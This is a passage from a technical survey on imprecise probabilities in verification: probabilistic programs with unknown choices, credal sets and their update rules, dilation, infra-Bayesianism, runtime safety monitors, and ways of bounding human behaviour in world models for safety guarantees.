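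Češka and colleagues handle fixed unknowns by colouring the states. A scheduler must take the same action in all states of one colour, so each colour acts like one of Imp's names. Their algorithm first ignores the colours and computes the highest conditional probability. If this is below the required level, no scheduler that respects the colours can reach that level. If the best scheduler respects the colours, the search is over. Otherwise, that scheduler takes some action α in one state and a different action β in another state of the same colour. The algorithm then splits the problem in two, forbidding α for that colour in one half and β in the other, and repeats these steps on each half.

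The problem is NP-hard, so the splitting can take a very long time, but it often ends early. In one benchmark, the task is to determine whether anyone could guess a cipher's secret from some possible output, and there are about 10^8 ways to fix the unknowns. The new method took 29 seconds, while the version based on restarts had not finished after 15 minutes. A problem about missed alarms in an airport monitor, with over 10^14 combinations, took 21 seconds. No method solved another benchmark with under 10^12 combinations, so the number of combinations alone is a poor predictor of difficulty.

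The basic method, without colours, also speeds up monitoring, where a monitor must recompute the danger after each new observation. In another airport model, it cut the average time to process 250 observations from 21.7 seconds to 0.42 seconds.

### From program to MDP in noDice

Gürtler and Kaminski use bisection inside noDice, where the harder task is to keep the MDP small. A puzzle from Liell-Cock and Staton can show the steps. As in the original, a family has two children and at least one is a boy, but the parents adopted one of them from an interstellar exchange programme, and nobody knows how likely such a child is to be a boy:

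```
alien = nflip()
human = flip(1/2)
observe(alien or human)
return alien and human
```

1. **Formulas.** noDice turns the program into two Boolean formulas over its coin flips. "Alien and human" gives the output, and "alien or human" is true when the evidence holds. A list records the flips in order, with a probability for each ordinary one and a mark for each nflip().
2. **Decision diagram.** It combines the formulas into a flow chart that branches on one flip at a time and ends in "true", "false" or "reject". The diagram merges identical parts and leaves out any flip that no longer affects the result.
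3. **MDP.** Each branching point becomes a state. A flip becomes a random move, and an nflip() becomes a choice between two actions.
4. **Conditional reachability.** Bisection finds the highest probability of ending in "true", given that the run doesn't end in "reject".

If the alien is a boy, the evidence holds, and the human is a boy half the time. If the alien is a girl, the output is always false. The highest probability that the output is true is therefore 1/2.

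Swapping the first two lines changes this to 1. The scheduler now sees the human child first and can make the alien the same sex. The evidence rules out families with two girls, so only families with two boys remain.

In noDice, the diagram must branch on the flips in an order that respects the program. Otherwise, a choice could come after a coin flip that it precedes in the program, which would give the scheduler information it doesn't have there. Dice, the purely probabilistic language that noDice extends, has no such restriction. For some formulas, a good order gives a diagram whose size grows in proportion to the number of flips, and a bad one gives a diagram of exponential size, so tools often try different orders.

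The main example returns to the runway and adds a sensor. The vehicle starts on the left and takes three steps, going slow or fast at each. After every step, the sensor reports the vehicle's position correctly 90% of the time and otherwise reports one of the three positions at random. In this example it reads "left", then "on the runway", then "across". Without these readings, the maximum probability that the vehicle is on the runway after three steps is 43.75%. Given the readings, noDice computes a maximum of about 3.6%. The driver reaches this maximum by going slow at every step, unless the vehicle is still on the left before the last step, in which case the driver goes fast. Choosing each speed by a fair coin toss gives about 2.2%.

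Gürtler and Kaminski compared noDice with the model checker Storm, which they gave the same problems written directly as MDPs:

| Benchmark | noDice | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| runway with 45 positions and 45 readings | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
| medical network (Hepar2) with some unknown inputs | 0.3 s | 24 s |
| logic formula with 40 variables, half of them unknown | 20 s | over 20 minutes |
| packet sent through 10,000 stages of a network | 67 s | 0.08 s |
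| contract-signing protocol with a dishonest party (Rabin-500) | 233 s | 0.3 s |

noDice does well when a model has many variables, since it merges situations that lead to the same results and never lists them separately. For the medical network, the direct MDP had about 10^19 states and noDice's had about 2,000. The last two problems need only a few variables to describe their state, so Storm can list the states in a fraction of a second while noDice builds its diagrams at great expense. Solving the final MDP took noDice at most about a second, whatever the share of unknown flips. Only the runway problems and a set about collecting coupons required conditional probabilities, and noDice was faster on all of these.

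### Three ways to bound an Imp program

Imp compiles programs to similar diagrams but treats the unknowns differently. To compute a probability, it gives the "true" end of the diagram the value 1 and the "false" end the value 0. It then works back through the diagram, averaging the two branches at each flip according to their probabilities. An unknown choice is a branching point whose weights stay open, and Liell-Cock and Staton offer three ways to fill them in. For k unknowns:

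| Method | Calculations on the diagram | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| enumeration | 2^k | exact bounds |
| gradient search | a limited number of steps | a value that the program can attain |
| interval arithmetic | one | bounds that contain the true range |

Enumeration tries every combination of true and false for the unknowns. If the program observes evidence, enumeration computes the conditional probability separately for each combination and discards combinations that make the evidence impossible. In the puzzle about the adopted child, the answer is 1/2 if the alien is a boy and 0 if the alien is a girl, so the range is [0, 1/2]. Intermediate probabilities can't widen this range, because if the alien is a boy with probability p, the answer is p/(1 + p), which never exceeds 1/2. In general, mixing two combinations gives a conditional probability between those of the two.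 Swapping the first two lines makes no difference in Imp, so the branching points in Imp's diagrams can come in any order.

Gradient search treats each unknown as a coin with an adjustable bias. One calculation gives both the program's expected score and the effect of a small change in each bias. The search then adjusts all the biases slightly to improve the score, and repeats. Every value it finds is achievable, so finding a 5% probability of harm proves that the upper probability is at least 5%. But the search can miss a higher probability. Suppose a program has two separate unknown bits and harm occurs if they agree. The search starts with both biases at 0.5, where the probability of harm is 1/2 and a small change in either bias has no effect, so it stops there even though the true maximum is 1. The usual remedy is to restart from random points, but this doesn't guarantee finding the maximum.

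Interval arithmetic errs the other way, giving bounds that can be too wide. It gives both branches of every unknown a weight of [0, 1] and adds and multiplies the intervals through the diagram. It does not enforce that the two weights add up to 1, or that an unknown has the same value wherever it appears. For the couriers who share a depot, a bet that wins 10 on green and loses 10 on blue is worth exactly 0. Interval arithmetic gives green and blue each a probability between 0 and 1/2 and combines these separately, which produces [−5, 5], the range for two separate depots. This bound is valid but does not help decide whether to take the bet.

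The system is safe according to the model if the interval bound on harm is below the limit, and unsafe if gradient search finds a value above the limit. Enumeration is necessary only when neither of these faster methods settles the question, though for a model with 40 unknowns it would take about a trillion calculations.

### Credal networks and logic programs

Statisticians encountered the same computational problem in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. A credal network replaces these probabilities with credal sets. Suppose the probability of a burglary on a given night is between 0.1% and 1%. An alarm rings in 95% of burglaries and has a 1% to 5% probability of ringing on other nights. If it rings, the probability of a burglary is highest when burglaries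 are most common and false alarms are rarest, at 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0099), or 49%. It is lowest, at 1.9%, when burglaries are rarest and false alarms are most common.

With two unknowns there are only four corners to check, but each further unknown doubles the number. Liell-Cock and Staton, citing work by Denis Mauá and Fabio Cozman, note that computing tight bounds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Ordinary Bayesian networks already have this difficulty. In a credal network, an algorithm must also search for the worst corner, and each candidate may require its own count.

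The difficulty also varies with what each unknown may depend on, as it did for imprecise Markov chains. Mauá and colleagues proved in 2014 that the problem is NP-hard under strong independence, even for tree-shaped networks in which all variables but one are binary. Under epistemic irrelevance, which allows each unknown to depend on more, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for trees.

Logic programs bring in unknowns by another route. A probabilistic logic program contains facts with probabilities and rules that derive further facts. Ellsberg's urn looks like this, where ":-" means "if":

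```
1/3 :: red.
green :- not red, not blue.
blue  :- not red, not green.
```

If the ball is red, neither rule applies. If it isn't, the rules allow it to be green (because it isn't blue) or blue (because it isn't green). Logicians call such self-supporting outcomes stable models. The program gives no probabilities for choosing between them, so under Cozman and Mauá's credal semantics, the 2/3 probability of "not red" may be divided between green and blue in any proportion. The lower probability of a statement is the total probability of the cases in which it holds in every stable model, and its upper probability is the total for the cases in which it holds in at least one.

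Such a program is a distribution over sets, like the survey with missing replies, which makes evidence easier to handle. The upper probability of a target, given the evidence, is U/(U + L), where U is the upper probability of "target and evidence" and L is the lower probability of "evidence without target". If the target is red and the evidence is that the ball isn't blue, U is 1/3 and L is 0, so the upper probability is 1. The lower probability has the same formula with "upper" and "lower" exchanged in the definitions of U and L, which gives (1/3)/(1/3 + 2/3), or 1/3.

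The formula works because one scheduler can attain both extremes when it chooses after the random facts are settled. It can turn each case into "target and evidence" where the rules allow, and otherwise avoid "evidence without target" where it can. In Gürtler and Kaminski's program, the scheduler instead chooses before further coin tosses, and its choice alters their odds. Choosing true maximises U at 0.5, choosing false minimises L at 0.14875, and no scheduler does both. The formula then gives 0.771, a valid upper bound but higher than the true maximum of 0.717.

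Computing U and L is hard even with the formula. The number of combinations of random facts grows exponentially with the number of facts, and for each combination a solver must determine whether a statement holds in all of its stable models or in at least one, which is itself a hard search problem.

### Loops and continuous variables

Like Imp, noDice cannot handle unbounded loops, because it needs a finite list of flips before it can build a diagram. It also requires every number to have a maximum value. Storm can analyse loops directly if the program has finitely many states. A 2024 extension of Dice supports unbounded repetition but not nondeterministic choice.

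Loops also make it less clear how to define the conditional probability. Jansen and colleagues consider a program that runs forever with probability 1/2, and otherwise tosses two fair coins and observes that at least one is heads. The probability that it ends with heads on the second coin depends on how endless runs are counted. If they count as agreeing with the evidence, since they never contradict it, the probability is (1/4)/(7/8), or 2/7. If only finished runs count, it is (1/4)/(3/8), or 2/3. Jansen and colleagues prefer the first definition, which treats a program without observations in the usual way. In another of their examples, the only run that satisfies every observation never ends and has probability 0, so the conditional probability is undefined.

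With continuous variables, even simple evidence can have probability 0, such as a thermometer reading of exactly 20.3 degrees when the true temperature can be any real number. Many probabilistic languages handle this with densities, but Gürtler and Kaminski found no support for nondeterministic choice in the ones they surveyed. Rounding gives the evidence a positive probability, and Liell-Cock and Staton suggest starting from a technique that approximates continuous variables with random bits. Češka and colleagues would like to extend their method to interval MDPs and stochastic games, where an opponent could influence both the evidence and the outcome.

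## How should a set of distributions be updated?

The tools in the last section condition every distribution in a set on the evidence and report the extremes. This is the usual way to update a credal set, but other rules can give incompatible answers. The usual rule also has odd effects. A bound can widen no matter what the evidence turns out to be, and the evidence can lead a cautious person to abandon a plan that was the best available before it came in.

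### The candidate rules

Let E be the evidence and let p range over the credal set. The generalised Bayes rule, the standard one in Walley's theory, conditions every member:

lower probability of A given E = the smallest value of p(A and E) / p(E).

The upper probability is the largest value of the same ratio. The formula works as it stands if every member gives E a positive probability. If some member gives E probability 0, Walley offers two ways to update. The regular extension drops the members that give E probability 0 and conditions the rest, while the natural extension returns the full range from 0 to 1 for any event that E neither implies nor excludes. Suppose a machine has a fault with probability between 0 and 10%, an alarm rings exactly when there is a fault, and 30% of faults are electrical. When the alarm rings, the regular extension gives an electrical fault a probability of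 30%. The natural extension gives 0 to 1, because the set includes a distribution under which faults never happen. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses the regular extension, and so in effect does Liell-Cock and Staton's Imp.

The maximum-likelihood rule keeps only the members that gave E the highest probability, and conditions those. Dempster's rule, from a related theory of evidence, takes two maxima separately:

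upper probability of A given E = largest p(A and E) / largest p(E).

These two rules agree on the urn and on the Monty Hall problem below, but not on every credal set. The geometric rule has the same form as Dempster's but uses lower probabilities and minima instead of upper probabilities and maxima.

In Ellsberg's urn, red has probability 1/3, green has an unknown probability g between 0 and 2/3, and blue has the rest. If we learn that the ball is not blue, the rules give:

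| Rule | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| generalised Bayes | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 |
| maximum likelihood, Dempster | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| geometric | 1 | 0 |

"Not blue" has probability 1/3 + g, which is highest when the urn has no blue balls, so the maximum-likelihood rule keeps only that urn. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove that for a broad class of credal sets, the probability ranges from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule lie inside the range from the generalised Bayes rule.

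A drawback of the wide range is that the generalised Bayes rule cannot learn from complete ignorance. If a distribution in the set gives A probability 0 or 1, conditioning leaves that probability unchanged. Allowing only priors that avoid these extremes doesn't necessarily help. Bradley considers a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 8 times in 10. If the set contains priors concentrated as tightly as you like near "always tails", some of them hardly change, and the probability of another head can still be almost anything. The set has to exclude such priors from the start, as the imprecise Dirichlet model from the stroke study does. With one imaginary toss, that model gives a range of 8/11 to 9/11 after 8 heads in 10.

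### Monty Hall with an unknown host

A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and there are goats behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and lets you switch. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other doors. Suppose that in this case he opens door 3 with an unknown probability h, instead of the 1/2 that textbooks assume.

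Switching wins whenever the car is not behind door 1, so it wins with probability 2/3, whatever h is. Liell-Cock and Staton write the game as an Imp program with one named choice for the host's habit, and the program returns the range [2/3, 2/3].

Suppose the host opens door 3. The probability that the car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3 is 1/3, and the probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 is h/3. Switching therefore wins with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + h/3), or 1/(1 + h). If the host opens door 2 instead, switching wins with probability 1/(2 − h).

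| Host's habit | Switching wins, door 3 open | Switching wins, door 2 open |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| h = 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| h = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The generalised Bayes rule gives a range of 1/2 to 1 whichever door the host opens, so we know before a door opens that the exact answer will become a range. Yet no single host produces 1/2 for both doors. Gong and Meng analyse the equivalent puzzle of three prisoners and a guard. They point out that each extreme relies on an assumption about the host that contradicts the one needed for the same extreme after the other door opens.

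Dempster's rule and the geometric rule give exact answers, but worse ones, because they can lead to what statisticians call a sure loss, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Under Dempster's rule, the chance that the car is behind door 1, the door you chose, rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens. Someone who believed this would sell a ticket that pays $6 if the car is behind door 1 for $2 before the host opens a door, then buy it back for $3 afterwards, losing $1 every time. Under the geometric rule, the chance falls from 1/3 to 0 whichever door the host opens, so the same person could buy the ticket for $2 and then give it away. Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule never leads to a sure loss. They also note that none of the three rules meets two basic demands at once, avoiding sure loss and being able to learn from complete ignorance.

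Dempster's rule makes more sense for a different kind of message, one that corrects the model rather than reporting an observation within it. In an example from Andrew Gelman, a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, nobody knows anything about their chances, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness only saw both events, nothing follows about the fight, and the generalised Bayes answer of 0 to 1 is reasonable. If the witness means that the coin decided the fight, the boxer's chance is 1/2, as Dempster's rule gives.

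### Dilation

In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first thorough study of this widening, which they called dilation. A simple example uses two independent coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads with unknown probability b. Someone tosses both out of sight and announces whether they landed the same way up.

Before the announcement, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is 1/2. Given "same", it is b, because the fair coin then shows heads exactly when the other coin does. Given "different", it is 1 − b. Since b may be anything from 0 to 1, the probability after either announcement ranges over the whole interval. The maximum-likelihood rule does not narrow this range, because "same" has probability 1/2 for every b, so the rule keeps every member of the set.

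Critics such as the philosopher Roger White regard this as a defect in sets of probabilities. Being told how a fair coin compares with a mystery coin seems no reason to lose confidence that the fair coin was fair. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that the effect also conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. If you hold a ticket that pays $10 if the fair coin landed heads, its lower expectation is $5 now and $0 after either announcement. If you know that you would sell the ticket for $1 after hearing the announcement, you should be willing to pay almost $4 to avoid hearing it.

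Bradley, among others, thinks the wide range is correct. If the mystery coin nearly always lands heads, "same" is excellent evidence that the fair coin landed heads, and if it nearly always lands tails, "same" is excellent evidence that the fair coin landed tails. Someone who has no idea of the bias has therefore received strong evidence but can't tell which outcome it supports, and the announcement looks irrelevant only for that reason. Bradley adds that someone validating a simulation should want to see the wide range, since it covers both ways in which two quantities might be related.

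Each range seems right as an account of what its announcement implies. But the probabilities of heads after "same" and "different" add up to 1 for every b, and the two ranges taken separately lose this link. Grünwald and Halpern call an update rule calibrated if each set of distributions it returns matches what the original model implies about all the occasions on which the rule returns that set. Conditioning returns "0 to 1" after either announcement, and over all those occasions the fair coin lands heads exactly half the time. Conditioning is therefore not calibrated in this example, whereas ignoring the announcement is.

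### A plan that falls apart

On Ellsberg's urn, as mentioned at the start, evidence can reverse a cautious bettor's choice between two of the bets. These are the lower probabilities of winning:

| | Red or blue | Green or blue |
|---|---|---|
| before any evidence | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| on learning that the ball is blue | 1 | 1 |
| on learning that it is not blue | 1/3 | 0 |

At first the bettor prefers betting on green or blue to betting on red or blue. The bettor then learns whether the ball is blue. If it is, both bets have won. If it isn't, the first bet can win only on green and the second only on red, and the bettor now prefers the second. The bettor has no reason to favour the original choice in either case and reverses it in one, which economists call dynamic inconsistency.

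Changing the update rule moves the problem to other bets. Dempster's rule gives green probability 2/3 once blue is ruled out, so the bettor still prefers the bet on green or blue. But when choosing between a bet on red and a bet on green, the bettor first prefers red, because red's minimum probability is 1/3 and green's is 0. After hearing "not blue", the bettor switches to green, which now has probability 2/3 against red's 1/3.

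Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal as a confusion between two games. In both, a bookie who wants the bettor to lose picks a distribution from the set. The bookie picks before the evidence appears in the first game and afterwards in the second. They prove that the bettor's best strategy in the first game is to choose the plan with the best worst case before seeing the evidence, and that the best strategy in the second is to condition every distribution in the set on the evidence and then take the action with the best worst case.

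A bookie who fills the urn before "not blue" has been settled can't hurt someone who has bet on green or blue by leaving out green balls, because blue balls must replace them and those also win. A bookie who fills it afterwards can, because blue can no longer win. Each strategy is consistent within its own game. The bettor in the table gets into trouble by planning against the early bookie and then acting as if the bookie were the late one.

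Choosing a plan in advance can work better than either conditioning on the evidence or ignoring it. Grünwald and Halpern show this with a version of Monty Hall that adds a small extra loss ε for switching to a door with a goat. The best plan in advance is still to switch every time, which wins with probability 2/3. Suppose instead that the player waits for the host to open a door, conditions on that, and then minimizes expected loss against the worst possible host. This player switches with probability only 1/(2 + ε), and so wins about half the time. A player who ignores which door the host opened does no better, because the extra loss then makes staying look best.

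### Rectangular sets and commitment

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the sets instead, to those that are rectangular. As in robust MDPs, a rectangular set contains every combination of its parts, which here are the probabilities it allows for the evidence and the conditional distributions it allows after each piece of evidence. As Grünwald and Halpern recount, Epstein and Schneider proved that a cautious decision-maker with such a set is dynamically consistent, provided that every member of the set gives every possible observation a positive probability. Epstein and Schneider also proved a converse, that preferences that are cautious and consistent in this way come from some rectangular set.

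With a rectangular set, it makes no difference when the bookie chooses, but making a set rectangular may require adding distributions we know to be false. In the urn, the probability of "not blue" and the probability of red given "not blue" both range from 1/3 to 1. If we allow all combinations, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1, although we know that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The bet on green or blue, which actually wins with probability 2/3, now has a lower probability of 0. The bettor is consistent, preferring red or blue both before and after the evidence, but the set no longer reflects the known probability of red.

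Whether a set of distributions is rectangular depends on what the bettor will learn. If the announcement says whether the ball is red, the urn's original set is already rectangular, because red always has probability 1/3 and the probability of green given that the ball isn't red can be anything from 0 to 1.

The alternative to changing the set is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. The urn bettor keeps the bet on green or blue after learning that the ball is not blue, though red now has the better lower probability. People may find this hard to do and to justify, but a program can store the plan and follow it. The program must work out in advance what to do after every possible observation, and the approach requires a reason to believe that the unknown was fixed before the observations began.

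### Infra-Bayesianism

Since 2020, AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can update as it goes along and still follow its best original plan. They started from a weakness of Bayesian learning, which is that its usual guarantees assume one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true, but a learner smaller than the world around it can't hold a complete description of that world.

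In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of distributions. For example, a learner watching a stream of bits might consider the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0", which contains every distribution over streams in which those bits are certain to be 0. The hypothesis can be true and useful even if no computer could predict the odd-numbered bits. When the learner also acts, a hypothesis assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over possible histories, and the learner judges the policy by its worst expected result over that set.

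The update keeps track of histories that the evidence has ruled out. For each member p, the agent keeps the probabilities of the histories that agree with the evidence E, without rescaling them, along with one number b(p), the expected payoff from all the other histories:

b(p) = sum over x outside E of p(x) · g(x),

where g(x) is what the agent would have received in history x. The value of a payoff f on the remaining histories is then

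the smallest value, over p, of b(p) + the sum over x in E of p(x) · f(x).

In the urn example, the prize is 1 and the bettor has learned "not blue". Both of the two-colour bets would have won on blue, so g is 1 there and b is 2/3 − g_green, where g_green is the probability of green. Switching to red is worth the smallest value of 1/3 + (2/3 − g_green), which is 1/3. Staying with green is worth g_green + (2/3 − g_green), which is always 2/3, so the bettor stays with green, as planned. If the bets had been on red alone and green alone, blue would have paid nothing and b would be 0. Red would then be worth 1/3 and green 0, so the bettor would stay with red, again as planned.

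Kosoy and Appel finally rescale the values so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect the ranking. For events, the rescaled rule becomes Dempster's rule if every lost history would have paid 1, and the geometric rule if every one would have paid 0. Those two rules fail as general accounts of evidence because each assumes a fixed payoff for lost histories, when that payoff varies from bet to bet.

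So the agent gets dynamic consistency without enlarging its set, but it must remember the payoffs it would have received in histories that can no longer happen. Because these payoffs can differ, two agents with the same evidence and options may rightly choose differently. The updated value also doesn't measure how likely anything is, which is often what people want to know.

In the learning theory, a policy's regret on a hypothesis is the gap between its worst-case expected loss and the lowest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve if the hypothesis were known. Given a prior over hypotheses, some policy minimises the average regret under mild conditions. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies drives the regret to zero on all of them as the future counts for more and more. If a countable class is learnable, the policies that are optimal for any prior giving each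 hypothesis positive weight also drive the regret to zero on all of them. Ordinary Bayesian learners have the same property. This result doesn't apply to classes with irreversible mistakes. For example, if one of two levers is fatal and which one depends on the hypothesis, there is no safe way to test which hypothesis is true.

The theory puts exact probabilities on hypotheses but not on outcomes, which may seem odd. Kosoy answers that the prior mostly determines how much regret on complicated hypotheses counts, and that the technical papers avoid the prior by bounding the regret for every hypothesis at once. In 2024 Kosoy proved bounds of this kind for bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and each option has an unknown credal set of outcomes. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to a general framework that includes reinforcement learning with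 finitely many states, against an environment that can react to the whole history. These bounds limit how much a learner loses while it learns, but they don't come with efficient algorithms.

### Re-checking a system while it runs

Suppose a verifier has approved a machine that causes harm on 1% of its missions, where the limit is 1.5%. A status light is on for half of all missions, and nobody knows how the light relates to harm. During each mission, a monitor reads the status light and repeats the check using the generalised Bayes rule. The probability of harm is then between 0 and 2%, whether the light is on or off. A monitor that stops the machine whenever the upper bound exceeds 1.5% will therefore stop every mission.

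Whether that is a mistake depends on what the limit covers. If it applies to each mission given everything known at the time, the monitor is right, because the probability of harm may be 2% when the light is on. If it applies to missions as a whole, the 1% figure still holds, because the probability can't be 2% both when the light is on and when it is off. Stopping only when the light is on would not improve the overall guarantee, because all the harm might occur when it is off. A verifier that sticks to its plan, or uses the infra-Bayesian update, takes this into account and lets the machine continue.

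The maximum-likelihood rule is dangerous for this purpose. Suppose there are two candidate models. One gives the latest reading probability 0.50 and implies a 10% chance of harm, while the other gives it 0.51 and implies 0.1%. The rule discards the first model on almost no evidence and reports a 0.1% chance of harm, whereas the generalised Bayes rule keeps both models and reports a chance of up to 10%. A more careful version of the maximum-likelihood rule would keep every model whose probability for the readings is at least, say, a tenth of the highest. In this example, it would keep both models even after 100 such readings.

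How much a monitor can narrow its range of probabilities also depends on whether the unknown stays the same. Suppose a good sensor errs on 1% of readings and a bad one on 30%, and the probability that the installed sensor is bad is between 10% and 50%. The next reading is then wrong with a probability between 3.9% and 15.5%. If the sensor stays the same and gives 20 correct readings, the generalised Bayes rule narrows this range to between 1.00% and 1.03%. Suppose instead that someone may swap the sensor before every reading, with the same odds of a bad one each time regardless of what came before. Those 20 readings then carry no information about the next one, so the range stays at 3.9% to 15.5%.

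## How can a world model bound human behaviour?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose leaving human behaviour nondeterministic, so the modeller doesn't have to predict what people will do but still has to decide which behaviours to include. If the set is too large, no useful system passes the check, and if it leaves out something that people do, the guarantee doesn't cover that behaviour.

Suppose an automated vehicle merges in front of a car whose driver may give way, keep the same speed or speed up. The probability of a collision is 0, 1% or 50% respectively. In 1,000 recorded merges, 900 drivers gave way, 95 kept their speed and 5 sped up. Here are five models of the driver, roughly in order from the weakest assumption to the strongest:

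| Assumption about drivers | Highest probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| they may do any of the three | 50% |
| they obey a rule against speeding up | 1% |
| 98% behave as in the records, and 2% may do anything | 1.3% |
| the frequency of each action lies in a 99% confidence interval | 3.2% |
| the frequencies are exactly those in the records | 0.35% |

The bounds don't fall steadily because the sets aren't nested. The rule excludes speeding up, which five drivers did, whereas the confidence intervals allow it in up to 6% of merges.

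### Physical limits and traffic rules

A world model can allow people to take any available action at any time, which requires no data, only a complete list of actions. Physical limits can narrow the possible actions without assuming anything about what people want. Suppose an automated car follows another at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 10 metres while reacting and 40 metres while braking. If the car in front could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 50 metres. If that car can't brake harder than 8 m/s², it travels another 25 metres before it stops, so a gap of 25 metres is enough. Assuming that its driver never brakes harder than 5 m/s² reduces the gap to 10 metres, but this relies on how the driver behaves rather than on what the car can physically do.

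Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye proposed in 2017, calculates safe distances in this way. Its limits on braking and acceleration describe reasonable driving, not everything a car can physically do. In the model, collisions happen only when someone breaks the rules. An automated car can therefore obey every rule and still collide with one of the drivers who speed up. The rules help to settle who is to blame, but a bound on the total probability of harm has to account for other people's mistakes.

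### A small share of arbitrary behaviour

A contamination model, an idea from robust statistics, combines a nominal distribution p with a small share ε of arbitrary behaviour. The credal set contains every mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, where q can be any distribution. The worst case is easy to compute:

upper expectation of f = (1 − ε) · (expected value of f under p) + ε · (largest value of f).

With ε = 0.02, the merging example gives 0.98 · 0.345% + 0.02 · 50%, or about 1.3%. The modeller needs a nominal model and a reason to believe that ε is large enough.

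When the same person acts repeatedly, the modeller also has to say what the 2% refers to. If 2% of drone operators may do anything throughout a mission, arbitrary behaviour occurs in at most 2% of missions. If instead each decision has an independent 2% chance of being arbitrary, a mission with 50 decisions has a probability of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, of including at least one arbitrary decision.

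### Intervals from data

Hoeffding's inequality turns observed frequencies into intervals. Given N independent observations and an error rate γ, the true probability lies within

δ = √(ln(2/γ) / 2N)

of the observed frequency, with probability at least 1 − γ. With 1,000 observations and 99% confidence, δ is about 0.05. Halving it takes four times as many observations.

For several intervals to all hold at once, the error rate has to be divided among them. In the merging example, each of the three actions gets an error rate of 0.01/3, which widens the intervals to ±0.057. For 10,000 unknown probabilities with 1,000 observations each, the intervals are still only ±0.085, but collecting that much data about people may be impractical.

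Hoeffding's inequality gives looser bounds than necessary for rare actions. An exact calculation for 5 events in 1,000 shows, with 99% confidence, that at most 1.3% of drivers speed up. That alone lowers the collision bound from 3.2% to 1.6%, even if every other driver keeps the same speed. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that intervals that reach down to 0 also make complex temporal properties harder to check, because verification then becomes similar to solving a game.

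*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) models individual drivers. People drove four courses in a simulator while a phone app sometimes prompted them to answer a call or a text. The researchers grouped the recordings into 150 situations by the road ahead and the driver's posture, and used the steering over the next 1.2 seconds to predict where the car would go. They then built a Markov chain for a road with two bends, gave each state a convex set of transition probabilities, and computed the probability of leaving the road.

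A detailed comparison for one driver used three kinds of model. Exact estimates gave probabilities that looked too low for judging danger, and intervals gave much higher ones that might be overcautious. A likelihood set, which contains every distribution that makes the data nearly as probable as the best-fitting one does, gave probabilities in between. In the results for three drivers, distraction affected some more than others.

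At a "confidence level" of 95%, the intervals in this study extend 5% of the estimate in each direction, so an estimate of 2% becomes 1.9% to 2.1% no matter how few observations support it. They are therefore not confidence intervals in the usual sense. For the same estimate, Hoeffding's inequality with 1,000 observations would give 0 to 6.3%. An action that nobody took in the simulator keeps a probability of exactly 0.

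### Learning while people change

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) updates probability intervals while the controller acts. The controller explores using the policy that would be best if every unknown probability were favourable, and counts the outcomes. At any time it can stop and compute a robust policy for the worst case within the current intervals.

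Besides Hoeffding intervals, they use a kind that treats the old interval as if it came from n earlier observations. If an action then occurs k times in N new observations, an endpoint P moves to

(nP + k) / (n + N).

Suppose an endpoint is 0.95, and people change their habits so that only 5 of the next 100 take the action. If n has grown to 10,000, the endpoint moves only to 0.94. If the software caps n at 100, it moves to 0.50.

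The tests used standard problems, such as a betting game and aircraft collision avoidance, with no human participants. The new intervals led to an optimal policy first on every problem. Policies based on single estimates sometimes did worse than predicted, while interval methods usually gave cautious predictions. In a further test, the success probabilities of two actions swapped partway through, and only the capped intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap. Suilen and colleagues left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because their guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes. The capped intervals adapt, but they come with no such guarantee. (The paper's formula for Hoeffding intervals over a whole model divides δ itself rather than the error rate. This looks like a slip, since it makes the intervals narrower when they should be wider.)

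### Counting people instead of actions

If ten drivers each merge 100 times, the thousand merges are not independent observations, because each driver's habits affect all of that driver's merges. One remedy is to treat each driver as a single sample.

Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, developed a suitable method for drones in changing weather. They sample whole days, each with its own wind conditions, and check a separate MDP for each day. Suppose the probability of a crash is at most 3% on every one of N sampled days, and exactly 3% on the worst. Then, with confidence β, it is at most 3% on at least a share

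(1 − β)^(1/N)

of all days. For 100 days and 99% confidence, this share is 95.5%. If the engineer fixes the limit in advance and 20 of the 100 days exceed it, the guaranteed share is 62.2%. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the model, and one of their drone models has 900 random parameters.

The calculation also works for people if the researchers sample them independently from the population that will use the system. The guaranteed share of the population is only 63% with ten drivers, however many merges each driver makes, and rises to 99.5% with 1,000 drivers.

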